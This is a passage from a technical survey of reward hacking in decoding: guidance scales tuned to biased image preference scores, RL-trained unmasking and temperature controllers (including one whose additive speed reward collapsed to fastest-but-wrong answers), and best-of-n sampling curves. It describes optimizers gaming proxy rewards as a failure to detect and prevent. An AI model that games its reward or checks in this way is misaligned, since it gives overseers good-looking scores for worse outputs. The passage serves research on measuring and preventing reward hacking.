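With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be noise. PAG's drop looks too large for a method whose effective scale is barely above the default, and on the 3,200 prompts of the Human Preference Dataset, PAG fell only from 68% to 65%. CFG++ and Z-Sampling still had large drops on those prompts, from 83% to 66% and from 91% to 72% respectively.

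CFG++ and Z-Sampling still score higher on HPS v2 than ordinary guidance after the correction, so they do something besides raising the scale. It is less certain that this improves the images, because HPS v2 could be scoring some other feature too highly. On 30,000 captions from the COCO photos, CFG++ had an FID of 17.27 (lower is better), compared with 16.07 for ordinary guidance at the matched scale and 13.56 at the default.

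*Guidance Matters* introduces TDG, a method deliberately designed to score well without improving images. TDG blanks out a random half of the prompt's tokens, runs the network a third time on what remains, and uses that weaker prediction to strengthen the guidance. A grid search over two of its settings selected the combination with the highest HPS v2 win rate against ordinary guidance. The team in the opening case chose its temperature by the same procedure, applied here with a biased score. On the 3,200 prompts, TDG won 67% of comparisons against ordinary guidance at the default scale but only 47% at TDG's effective scale of 8.31, so the search had mostly found an indirect way to raise the guidance scale.

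The same bias works against APG, a sampler designed to prevent oversaturation. At nearly the same scale, ordinary guidance got a higher HPS v2 score than APG on about 80% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts, while the two split the aesthetic score comparisons almost evenly. A developer who selected samplers by HPS v2 would therefore reject APG. This is hard to reconcile with the average HPS v2 scores in *Guidance Matters*, which are slightly higher for APG than for ordinary guidance at the default scale (28.70 against 28.51), although APG won only 20% of those comparisons. If both results are right, a few large wins must have outweighed many small losses.

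### How much of the gain is real

*Guidance Matters* judged true quality from example images, FID, the Inception Score and the aesthetic score. It reports no human ratings, so it is unclear how much of the rise in preference scores people would agree with. Some of the rise does reflect an improvement. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, counts, colors and positions, ordinary guidance scored 55.84% at the default scale, 58.13% at 8.81 and 59.57% at 14.12, though only 56.48% at 16.05. *Guidance Matters* treats these increases as part of the evaluation problem because they can be wrongly credited to a new method, but users still benefit when images match their prompts more closely.

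FID is also inconclusive. It worsened at larger scales, but diversity fell too. On another benchmark, OneIG-Bench, the diversity score fell from 0.44 at a scale of 5.5 to 0.40 at 10. Saharia and colleagues also note that FID doesn't fully match perceived quality, so they used human raters.

People may like some of the extra color, too. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* reviews studies in which viewers preferred slightly more colorful photographs to the originals, and more saturated colors in general as long as they were not too vivid. In the experiments in *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, viewers got more pleasure from pleasant pictures when the colors were more saturated. The paper suggests there is an optimal level of saturation, since a picture also has to look natural.

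If so, human approval probably rises with the guidance scale at first and then falls. Under Khalaf and colleagues' definition, reward hacking begins at that peak. Because the damage is visible at a scale of 20, the peak very likely comes earlier, while HPS v2 is still rising. But nobody can tell from these experiments whether it is at 7 or at 14, so a developer who raised the scale from 5.5 to 8 because it increased the HPS v2 score might well have made the right choice. Finding the peak would require generating images at many scales and having people rate the same images that HPS v2 scores.

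Even human ratings might not resolve everything, because raters have biases of their own. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, told 47 participants that a set of faces was AI-generated and asked them to rank the faces. Half were real photographs, and among those, participants gave higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did so even when the instructions asked only about image fidelity, although the effect was larger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. Attractiveness was also the facial attribute that correlated most strongly with the scores of four of five preference models, with a correlation of 0.68 for HPS v2.1.

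A reward model can thus reproduce people's choices accurately and still measure image quality poorly. If the raters themselves prefer saturated images, collecting more votes of the same kind won't remove that preference. A developer who wants images that win quick side-by-side votes could reasonably choose a higher guidance scale than one who wants natural colors, and the same increase could be reward hacking for the second developer but not for the first.

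### Guidance in masked text models

Guidance also works on language models that fill in masked tokens. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, ran LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, on 13 tasks that required the text to meet a constraint, such as including given keywords or avoiding commas. At each step the sampler replaces the prompted token scores $\ell^{c}$ with

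$$\ell^{c} + w\,(\ell^{c} - \ell^{u}),$$

where $\ell^{u}$ are the scores without the prompt. The weight $w$ is one less than the guidance scale used for images, so $w = 0$ means no guidance. Zhou and colleagues tested nine weights from 0 to 4, with 200 prompts per task and 24 outputs for each prompt and weight. On seven tasks they also measured perplexity with GPT-2, as a rough guide to fluency. Three of the tasks illustrate the results:

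| Weight | Length control: success | Perplexity | Sentiment: success | Perplexity | Ten keywords: success | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 255 | 59% | 84 | 38% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 121 | 67% | 31 | 64% | 32 |
| 2 | 81% | 257 | 64% | 53 | 73% | 51 |
| 4 | 57% | 1,364 | 58% | 132 | 63% | 128 |

Low guidance weights improved both perplexity and success, but high weights worsened them. Perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5 on all seven tasks, and at 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times as high. Success at a weight of 4 was below its best value on all 13 tasks, though by only one point on the task that banned commas. On three tasks it was lower than with no guidance. About 62% of prompts needed guidance to do well, while 9% did worse at high weights without a comparable gain at lower ones. The shares were similar for a second model, Dream-7B (63% and 10%).

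Zhou and colleagues explain why more guidance doesn't always help. For a small weight, one guided step changes the chance of eventual success by approximately

$$w \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(\delta, q),$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in scores for each possible next step and $q$ is the chance of success if the unguided model continues from there. Guidance helps only when it favors steps that lead to success, and it does harm when the covariance is negative. Tokens that the prompt makes more likely are often the right ones, but nothing guarantees it.

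These experiments used no reward model, so they show damage from strong guidance but not the exploitation of a learned score. A developer who tuned the weight on success alone would also avoid the worst of that damage, because success falls again at higher weights. For the ten-keyword task, the best weight was 2, where perplexity was 51, compared with 32 at a weight of 0.5. That is a real loss of fluency if perplexity is a fair guide, though repetitive text can also have low perplexity, as in the beam search loops from GPT-2. In the image experiments, by contrast, HPS v2 was still rising at the highest scale tested.

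Guidance can also vary during decoding. On the sentiment task at a weight of 2, Zhou and colleagues raised success from 66.6% to 70.8% by switching guidance off partway through, at a point chosen for each prompt. Other researchers learn the whole guidance schedule from a reward.

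## Learned decoding schedules over a frozen model

A developer who picks one temperature or guidance scale out of 20 passes only about four bits of information from the reward to the decoder. A learned schedule removes that limit. A small controller network makes a new decoding choice at every step, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights, often several hundred thousand of them, to increase the reward. The generative model stays frozen, but the controller can learn to exploit the reward.

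### Decoding as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action in some state, and the next state depends only on that state and action. In decoding, the state is the prompt plus the unfinished output. The agent is a controller that receives a summary of this state, such as the frozen model's confidence in its predictions or its internal activations (hidden states). The action is a decoding choice, such as a temperature for the next token. The frozen model, which is part of the environment, decodes with that choice to produce the next state. A reward function scores the finished output, and training makes the choices behind above-average scores more likely.

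Jazbec and colleagues set up masked diffusion this way, mainly with LLaDA, which starts with an answer of 256 masked positions. At each step, LLaDA predicts a token for every masked position, and the sampler selects which predictions to keep. Keeping one per step takes 256 runs of the model. Keeping several is faster but riskier, because the model predicts each token without taking into account the tokens chosen for the other masked positions.

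Suppose two masked positions will hold the name of a city, and the possibilities are New Haven (45%), San Diego (30%) and San Jose (25%). The most likely first word is "San", at 55%, and the most likely second word is "Haven", at 45%. A sampler that fills both positions at once with their most likely words writes "San Haven", which has zero probability. If it fills the first position and runs the model again before filling the second, it gets "San Diego". So even though the frozen model supplies every word, a bad schedule can produce text that the model would almost never write if it filled one position at a time.

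The controller is a one-layer transformer with 300,000 parameters. It receives the step number and, for each position, the probability of the most likely token and whether the position is still masked. It returns a probability of filling each position, and the sampler draws at random with that probability to decide whether to fill it. Since the controller never receives the words, it can't learn directly that a reward overrates a particular phrase.

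Jazbec and colleagues trained the unmasking policy on about 15,000 math problems using GRPO. For each question, the system generates eight answers and calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the unmasking choices that produced an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. LLaDA always supplied its most likely token, so the answers in a group differed only because of the unmasking choices.

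### A speed penalty that favored wrong answers

Jazbec and colleagues wanted answers that were both correct and fast. Let $r$ be the score for correctness, $n$ the number of steps taken, $T$ the maximum number of steps, and $\alpha$ the importance of speed. They tried an additive and a multiplicative reward:

$$R_{\text{add}} = r - \alpha\,\frac{n}{T}, \qquad R_{\text{mult}} = r\left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

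The additive version led to what they call reward hacking. To see why, take a group of four wrong answers, with $r = 0$ for each, $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 1$:

| Steps taken | Additive reward | Advantage | Multiplicative reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The controller learns from this group to answer faster under the additive reward, although speed did not help it answer correctly, but it learns nothing under the multiplicative reward. Groups like this are common early in training because the controller starts from random weights and gets most questions wrong.

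One right answer in the group doesn't fully fix the problem. If the 90-step answer is right and earns $r = 1$, its additive reward becomes 0.1 and the group average becomes −0.25. The right answer then has an advantage of +0.35, but the wrong 10-step answer still has +0.15. With the multiplicative reward, the right answer has an advantage of +0.075 and each wrong one has −0.025. A wrong answer can never have a positive advantage under the multiplicative reward, because its reward is zero and the group average can't be below zero.

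This protection depends on wrong answers earning exactly zero. If a checker gave 0.2 for neat formatting, a wrong answer would earn 0.18 after 10 steps and 0.02 after 90, and a group of only wrong answers would again train the controller to use fewer steps.

In the experiment, with $\alpha = 1$, the training reward rose under both formulas. But under the additive one, the controller learned to fill everything at once, so the number of steps fell to the minimum for every input. Someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

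The additive reward probably does not rank the collapsed controller highest. In the main experiments, LLaDA filled its answer in eight blocks of 32 positions, so the minimum was eight steps. Filling each block in a single step gives 20.6% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The controller trained with the multiplicative reward at $\alpha = 1$ averaged 50.7 steps and 76.6% accuracy. If a right answer scores 1 and the limit is 256 steps, the additive reward is about 0.17 for the eight-step schedule and 0.57 for the slower controller. Training seems to have got stuck because, once a controller always fills everything at once, the answers in a group are identical and comparing them provides no training signal.

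This case therefore differs from the guidance scale, where higher preference scores went with worse images. It would not count as reward hacking under *GARDO*'s stricter definition, because a controller that truly maximized the reward would have been good. It meets Khalaf and colleagues' definition only if accuracy fell as the reward rose, and the published curves for this comparison show reward and step counts, not accuracy.

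If $\alpha$ is large, the multiplicative reward can also favor a controller that is usually wrong. At $\alpha = 10$, Jazbec and colleagues got a controller that averaged 10.3 steps and 35.2% accuracy on GSM8K. Its reward is about 0.23, compared with 0.08 for the slower and far more accurate controller. A developer who needs answers in ten steps may accept this, since Fast-dLLM, a popular hand-written rule, reached only 17.5% at about that speed, but for anyone else $\alpha$ is set too high.

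Jazbec and colleagues also ran into reward hacking through a safeguard. The random draws sometimes select no position. When this happens in deployment, the sampler fills the position with the highest probability so that generation always finishes. Using this rule during training proved prone to reward hacking, probably because a controller that never selected a position would still get complete answers, filled in one position at a time, and would be rewarded whenever they were right. They therefore dropped the rule during training and scored answers with any gaps left in. Answers with gaps earned little or no reward, and the controllers soon learned to fill every position.

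### Confidence is a proxy too

Hand-written schedules also optimize something, usually the model's confidence. Fast-dLLM keeps every prediction whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and a simpler rule keeps a fixed number of the most confident ones. Selecting by confidence works well with blocks of 32 positions, where Fast-dLLM reached 79.7% on GSM8K in about 82 steps, compared with 80.0% in about 83 for a learned controller.

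Without blocks, the simpler rule became less accurate as it became more selective. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with 32 steps to 38.9% with 64 and 33.6% with 256, where it kept only the most confident prediction at each step. Jazbec and colleagues attribute the problem with confidence rules to LLaDA's fine-tuning, which left the model overconfident about the padding tokens that fill unused space at the end of an answer. The rules fill in those tokens first and tend to work backward. The drop in accuracy is overoptimization with frozen weights and no learned controller. A controller trained on correctness, also without blocks, reached 61.8% in about 93 steps. When its training groups also included answers from Fast-dLLM working in blocks, it reached 77.2% in about 70.

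The controllers learned behavior that was partly specific to the data and model they were trained on. Those trained on math did worse than Fast-dLLM at writing code, especially on the HumanEval benchmark, and training on code narrowed the gap. The fastest controller lost its advantage when Jazbec and colleagues moved it to Dream, another diffusion language model. They suggest it had overfitted to patterns in LLaDA's confidence.

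### What other unmasking controllers optimize

*ReMaRL* needs no speed penalty because it fixes the number of model runs in advance. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training discards any group in which all answers received the same reward. The controller starts as a confidence rule and learns corrections to it. With eight runs per answer, it reached 53.6% on GSM8K, compared with 42.3% for the confidence rule with a tuned temperature.

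*ReMaRL* includes no separate test for reward hacking. This matters little for math, because accuracy on new problems is close to what a user wants, though faulty reasoning can still produce a correct answer. For code, the controller trained on one collection of problems and also scored well on two others, so it is less likely to have learned an exploit specific to the training tests, but automated tests can still miss bugs. The paper notes that open-ended writing would need a different reward.

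*Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) also relies on checkable answers, but penalizes the controller when the distribution of its finished outputs moves away from that of a strong hand-written rule. *ReMaRL* and Jazbec et al. use no such penalty.

*Scheduling Thoughts* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to choose the order in which to reveal the tokens of a reference answer. The reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that the frozen model gives to each correct token just before it appears. Because the text is fixed in advance, the controller can't raise this reward by steering toward bland text, as in the likelihood trap, where GPT-2's most probable text was repetitive or empty. On Sudoku, the learned order solved 91.8% of puzzles, compared with 82.0% for the best hand-written order. The remaining weakness is that in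 actual use the model must continue from its own tokens, including the wrong ones.

Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, trained controllers by imitation, with no reward. They recorded how Fast-dLLM filled in its answers, then labeled which predictions a controller could safely have kept earlier. Previous work had counted a prediction as safe if it matched the final text. Sakurai and colleagues found that 28.7% of those labels were too generous, because keeping the tokens early led to a state that the original run never reached. The predictions were right, but the original run had first filled another position that the model was still getting wrong. Stricter labels improved accuracy at the same number of steps, mainly at high speeds. So a controller can learn the wrong behavior from a proxy even without reinforcement learning. They also warn that changes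 in decoding may affect output safety, which they did not evaluate.

An extension described in *The Path Matters* (2026) is the design most exposed to the biases of reward models. Its controller decides which predicted tokens to accept, and a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the finished answer. For code, a further rule stops obviously invalid programs from earning a high score by accident and penalizes syntax errors more than crashes. Bad code that runs can still earn a high score from the reward model.

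An acceptance controller might also exploit a reward's bias toward length. Accepting padding tokens early leaves less room for the answer, so delaying them lets the model write more. The controller could do this without access to the words. A simple check would be to compare answer lengths before and after training, along with human ratings of answers of similar length.

### Controllers for temperature and top-p

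In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small networks called Learned Decoding Adapters to control decoding in a frozen Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model that writes from left to right. One version picks a sampling strategy once per prompt. Another picks one of four temperatures at every token, based on the model's hidden state and the number of tokens left.

Both versions receive a reward only for correct math answers or working programs, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues trained their temperature network partly on a reward model's scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the per-token version that tracked its token budget solved 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for greedy decoding. A version given only the entropy of the next token (a measure of the model's uncertainty) solved 72.0%, so most of the gain depended on other information.

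Su and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, but changing the temperature is unlikely to make a wrong math answer pass as correct. An exploit would be harder to rule out with a softer reward. They found that the controller was usually more deterministic where the model was already confident, but no simple rule fully explained its choices, so it would be difficult to identify an exploit from the controller's behavior.

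Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a softer reward of this kind in *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*. Their controller sets temperature (0.2 to 1.2) and top-p (0.8 to 1.0) at each token while a frozen model writes summaries. Half the reward's weight is on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The rest depends on length, coverage of longer words from the source, repetition, and whether the summary contains sentence-ending punctuation.

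They compared the controller with greedy decoding and with a fixed temperature of 0.3, using two small models and three datasets. The controller earned the highest reward in all six combinations. They then varied the reward for one of them, in which a 2-billion-parameter Granite model summarized scientific papers. Each row below uses the same reward for training and scoring, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

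| Reward | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap only | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.169 |
| Overlap, length and repetition | 0.335 | 0.400 | 0.448 |
| Full reward without coverage | 0.219 | 0.275 | 0.349 |
| Full reward, weaker repetition penalty | 0.431 | 0.462 | 0.503 |
| Full reward, different scaling | 0.302 | 0.323 | 0.382 |
| Full reward | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 |

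The controller did no better than the fixed temperature when the reward was overlap alone, but beat it by 9% to 28% when the reward also included terms for length and repetition. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that overlap alone is too poor a reward and that the extra terms are critical. However, the results would look the same if the controller had found ways to satisfy those terms without writing better summaries, and sampling settings can easily change a summary's length and repetition. Readers do care about both, so the gains may be real. Checking this would require human ratings, or at least a measure not used in training, because an experiment that measures only the proxy reward can't detect reward hacking.

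It is also unclear how much the controller learned, because much of its advantage may come from sampling at a higher temperature than the baseline. A controller whose outputs start near zero would set a temperature of about 0.7, the middle of its range, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed temperature that high. In one run, with a small Qwen model on how-to articles, the reward fell by 44% between the first and last checkpoints, yet the controller still beat the fixed-temperature baseline by 46%. Each run used only 100 prompts, so noise could account for some of this.

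Bhardwaj and colleagues describe adapting the decoder as a lower-risk way for a model to improve itself than updating its weights, because a developer can switch the controller off and get the original model back. That is an advantage once someone has noticed a problem, but it doesn't help them detect one.

### Learned guidance weights

A controller can also set the guidance scale. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) trains one with reinforcement learning for diffusion language models and holds each choice for several steps, which leaves fewer decisions to learn and prevents abrupt changes. For images, *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to set the scale from the prompt and the stage of denoising. Because the reward is a differentiable function of the image, the network can be trained with gradients, which show how a change in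 the scale would change the score, instead of by trial and error.

They warn that optimizing the reward directly "may lead to reward hacking", so they added a second loss based on real images. Training takes a real image, adds noise, and removes part of the noise with guidance. The result should resemble the same image with less noise added in the first place. If guidance pushes the colors or shapes too far, the two differ and the loss rises. The total loss is

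$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$ is the negative of the average reward and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The reward was the CLIP score for similarity to the prompt. Galashov and colleagues tested the method on captions from the COCO photos. They express guidance as a weight that is one less than the guidance scale, so their fixed weight of 7.5 is a scale of 8.5. Lower FID is better:

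| Guidance | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.74 | 0.278 |
| Fixed weight of 7.5 | 31.2 | 0.306 |
| Learned from the consistency loss | 18.01 | 0.295 |
| Learned from both losses | 28.37 | 0.306 |

Adding the reward raised the CLIP score by 0.011, to the level of the fixed guidance scale, but removed about four-fifths of the FID advantage that the consistency loss alone had over that scale. FID was then worse than with no guidance, though still somewhat better than with the fixed scale. The consistency loss therefore didn't prevent the familiar trade-off in which turning up the guidance scale by hand improves the CLIP score but worsens FID.

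This may or may not be reward hacking. Galashov and colleagues judged that the images matched their prompts better, and FID also worsens when images merely become less varied. They report no human ratings and no results from training on the reward alone, so we don't know how bad the hacking they feared would have been or how much of it the second loss prevented. A smaller $\gamma$ would presumably have preserved more of the FID gain, but choosing $\gamma$ well requires a measure of quality other than the CLIP score.

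## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can exploit a flaw in the reward model without any training, because the reward model chooses among finished answers. The flaw can therefore affect the first answer a user sees, whereas a controller needs thousands of training examples before it can learn an exploit. The team in the opening case did this second, sampling sixteen answers to each question. Researchers have measured reward hacking more carefully for best-of-n sampling than for temperature or guidance.

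### The algorithm and its KL divergence

For each prompt, the system draws n outputs independently from the frozen model, computes the proxy reward of each, and returns the output with the highest. To see how far this moves the output distribution, rank everything the model might write by proxy reward, and let $u$ be an output's percentile in that ranking, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws has density

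$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{\,n-1},$$

because any of the n draws can be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all land below it. Putting this density into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence from the base distribution is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once n is large, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3 nats, so each further step away from the base distribution takes more computation than the last. These figures assume that no two outputs tie, so the real divergence is smaller if the model often repeats itself.

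The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the divergence is the same for an excellent reward model and a useless one. It measures how strongly the developer has selected, but not whether the selection improved the outputs.

### The winner's curse in numbers

Suppose four answers all deserve 6 points out of 10, and the reward model gives them 5.2, 5.9, 6.3 and 7.1. Best-of-n returns the last one, which looks 1.1 points better than it is. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winning score is too high by 1.03 points on average with 4 candidates, 1.77 with 16 and 3.24 with 1,000. This would mislead a team that used the winning scores to report answer quality, but users are no worse off, since all the candidates are equally good.

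Users lose when the highest scores go to worse answers. Take an invented model that gives three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of samples | True reward | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 9% | 8 | 8 |
| Long and confident, but wrong | 1% | 2 | 9 |

Best-of-n returns a wrong answer whenever the candidates include one, a good answer if they include a good one and no wrong one, and otherwise an ordinary answer. The averages are then:

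| n | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.31 | 5.24 |
| 4 | 6.07 | 5.80 |
| 16 | 7.59 | 6.55 |
| 64 | 8.47 | 5.15 |
| 256 | 8.92 | 2.46 |

At first, extra samples mostly help find good answers. The true reward peaks at n = 17, and beyond that extra samples lower it because they mostly add chances for a wrong answer to be selected. By n = 64, users would be slightly better off with no selection. The proxy reward rises throughout, so this is reward hacking, even though the model has learned nothing and 99% of what it writes is fine. The team's choice of n = 16 happens to be nearly optimal here, but the team couldn't have worked that out from the proxy scores.

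### The first careful measurements

Gao and colleagues traced such curves for real reward models. Their frozen model, from the GPT-3 series, had 1.2 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. To train the proxies, they took 100,000 pairs of its answers, labeled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as better, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then used each proxy to select the best of n answers and recorded the gold scores of the selected answers. They scaled the gold scores so that the frozen model's average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

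As n grew, the average gold score of the winners rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold scores:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Reinforcement learning needed a different formula from best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it with an experiment up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new gold scores well. That is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because a curve with two free parameters and some choice of formula is easy to fit after the fact.

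The two terms correspond roughly to the two kinds of error described earlier. If quality and noise were both normally distributed, the expected quality of the winner would grow almost in proportion to $d$, because the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is 1.30 times $d$ at n = 16 and 1.33 times $d$ at n = 1,000. So the $\alpha d$ term is about what noise alone would produce, with a lower $\alpha$ for a noisier proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta d^2$ term, which makes the curve turn down, mainly to extremal error.

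Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and $\beta$ changed smoothly enough with size to be predictable. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while using four times as many different comparisons raised it considerably.

Using a larger frozen model did little to reduce reward hacking when Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes they tried. Selection improved the larger model's answers less because they were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly as large.

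These curves are averages over many prompts, and on a single prompt the path is erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
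| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n sampling selected the right answer at n = 10 but worse ones at larger n. The gold model, which only stands in for human judgment, also scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer.

### Finding the peak

The formula makes it easy to work out where selection should stop. The slope of $R$ is

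$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d,$$

which is zero at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. The KL divergence at the peak is therefore $\alpha^2 / 4\beta^2$, and the gold reward there is $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$. At twice that $d$, or four times the KL divergence, the reward is back to zero, the level of the frozen model without selection.

Take an invented proxy with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats. Solving $\ln n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives an n of about 147. A second proxy with the same $\alpha$ but twice the $\beta$ peaks at 1 nat, or about 6 samples:

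| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With the first proxy, the choice of n hardly matters over a wide range. Sixteen samples capture 90% of the possible gain, and a developer who overshoots to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. With the second, sixteen samples are already too many, and 1,000 leave users worse off than no selection would. The safe number of samples therefore depends on $\beta$, and estimating $\beta$ requires at least some measurements of the true reward.

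### How many times the curve can turn

A rise followed by a fall is one possible shape among several. Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove which shapes can occur. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at proxy percentile $u$. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n\,u^{\,n-1}\, du.$$

Raising n shifts weight toward the samples that the proxy reward ranks highest. In one illustration, the expected true reward at proxy-reward percentile $u$ is $r(u)$, which is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$ and scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward of the selected sample is then 0.19 for n = 1, 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, 0.32 for n = 80 and 0.03 for n = 1,000.

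Their theorem states that $f$ either always moves in the same direction or has exactly one peak or trough. That leaves four patterns:

| Pattern | True reward at first | True reward later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

Khalaf and colleagues assign a proxy to one of these by the slope of $r(u)$ at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top determines what happens at large n. If the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them, the true reward must eventually fall. The slope at the bottom is a less reliable guide to the start of the curve, because n begins at 1, where the whole ranking counts. Going from one sample to two changes the expected true reward by twice the covariance between $r(u)$ and $u$, so a second sample helps exactly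 when true reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated across the model's ordinary outputs.

The theorem's name, "inevitability of reward hacking", is stronger than what the theorem would establish even if it were fully correct. Hacking follows when the proxy is a useful guide overall but misleading for the highest-scoring outputs. The theorem also allows for steady improvement, which happens when the proxy ranks outputs correctly.

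The theorem is also too broad as stated, since it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 40th and 60th percentiles and again between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else. Then

$$f(n) = (0.6^n - 0.4^n) + (0.9999^n - 0.99^n),$$

which is 0.21 at n = 1, 0.22 at 2, 0.09 at 8, 0.90 at 1,000 and 0.37 at 10,000. The curve turns three times. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if $r(u)$ itself has a single peak or a single trough along the proxy ranking.

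The restriction matters when choosing n. A developer who sees quality fall between 2 samples and 8 can't conclude that larger values will be worse unless $r(u)$ has a simple shape, and a real reward model's errors may not be that simple.

### Experiments with built-in and trained errors

Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The researchers made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the best summaries (the top 5% to 20%, depending on the run), where they reversed the relationship so that better summaries got lower proxy scores. As n increased to 1,000, the true reward rose and then fell, and the damage grew with the share of reversed scores. Because the researchers built the fault into the proxy, the experiment confirms the mechanism but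 doesn't measure how often real reward models have such a fault.

The second experiment used trained proxies. A frozen model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 instructions. The gold scores came from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either clean or with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained each version four times from different random seeds.

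Reward hacking appeared in some runs with clean labels, and it was more pronounced with noisy labels and easier to see with less training data. But in some runs the true reward declined from the first extra sample, and in others it fell or stayed flat before rising suddenly at large n. All the proxies learned from the same gold model and judged the same answers, so a developer couldn't have counted on a particular pattern even in one narrow setting.

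Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with a large training set the proxy's errors may appear early, so that quality drops at once. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data improved gold scores. The proxies here were tiny, and a quarter of the labels were wrong in the noisy runs, so neither result should be treated as conclusive for a large modern reward model.

### Best-of-n on problems with known answers

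On math problems, an experimenter can replace the gold model with the correct answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the frozen model and up to 512 samples per problem, which is 5.2 nats. Their main proxy was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The problems came from GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks. They propose a safeguard, but their baseline is ordinary best-of-n without it:

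| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

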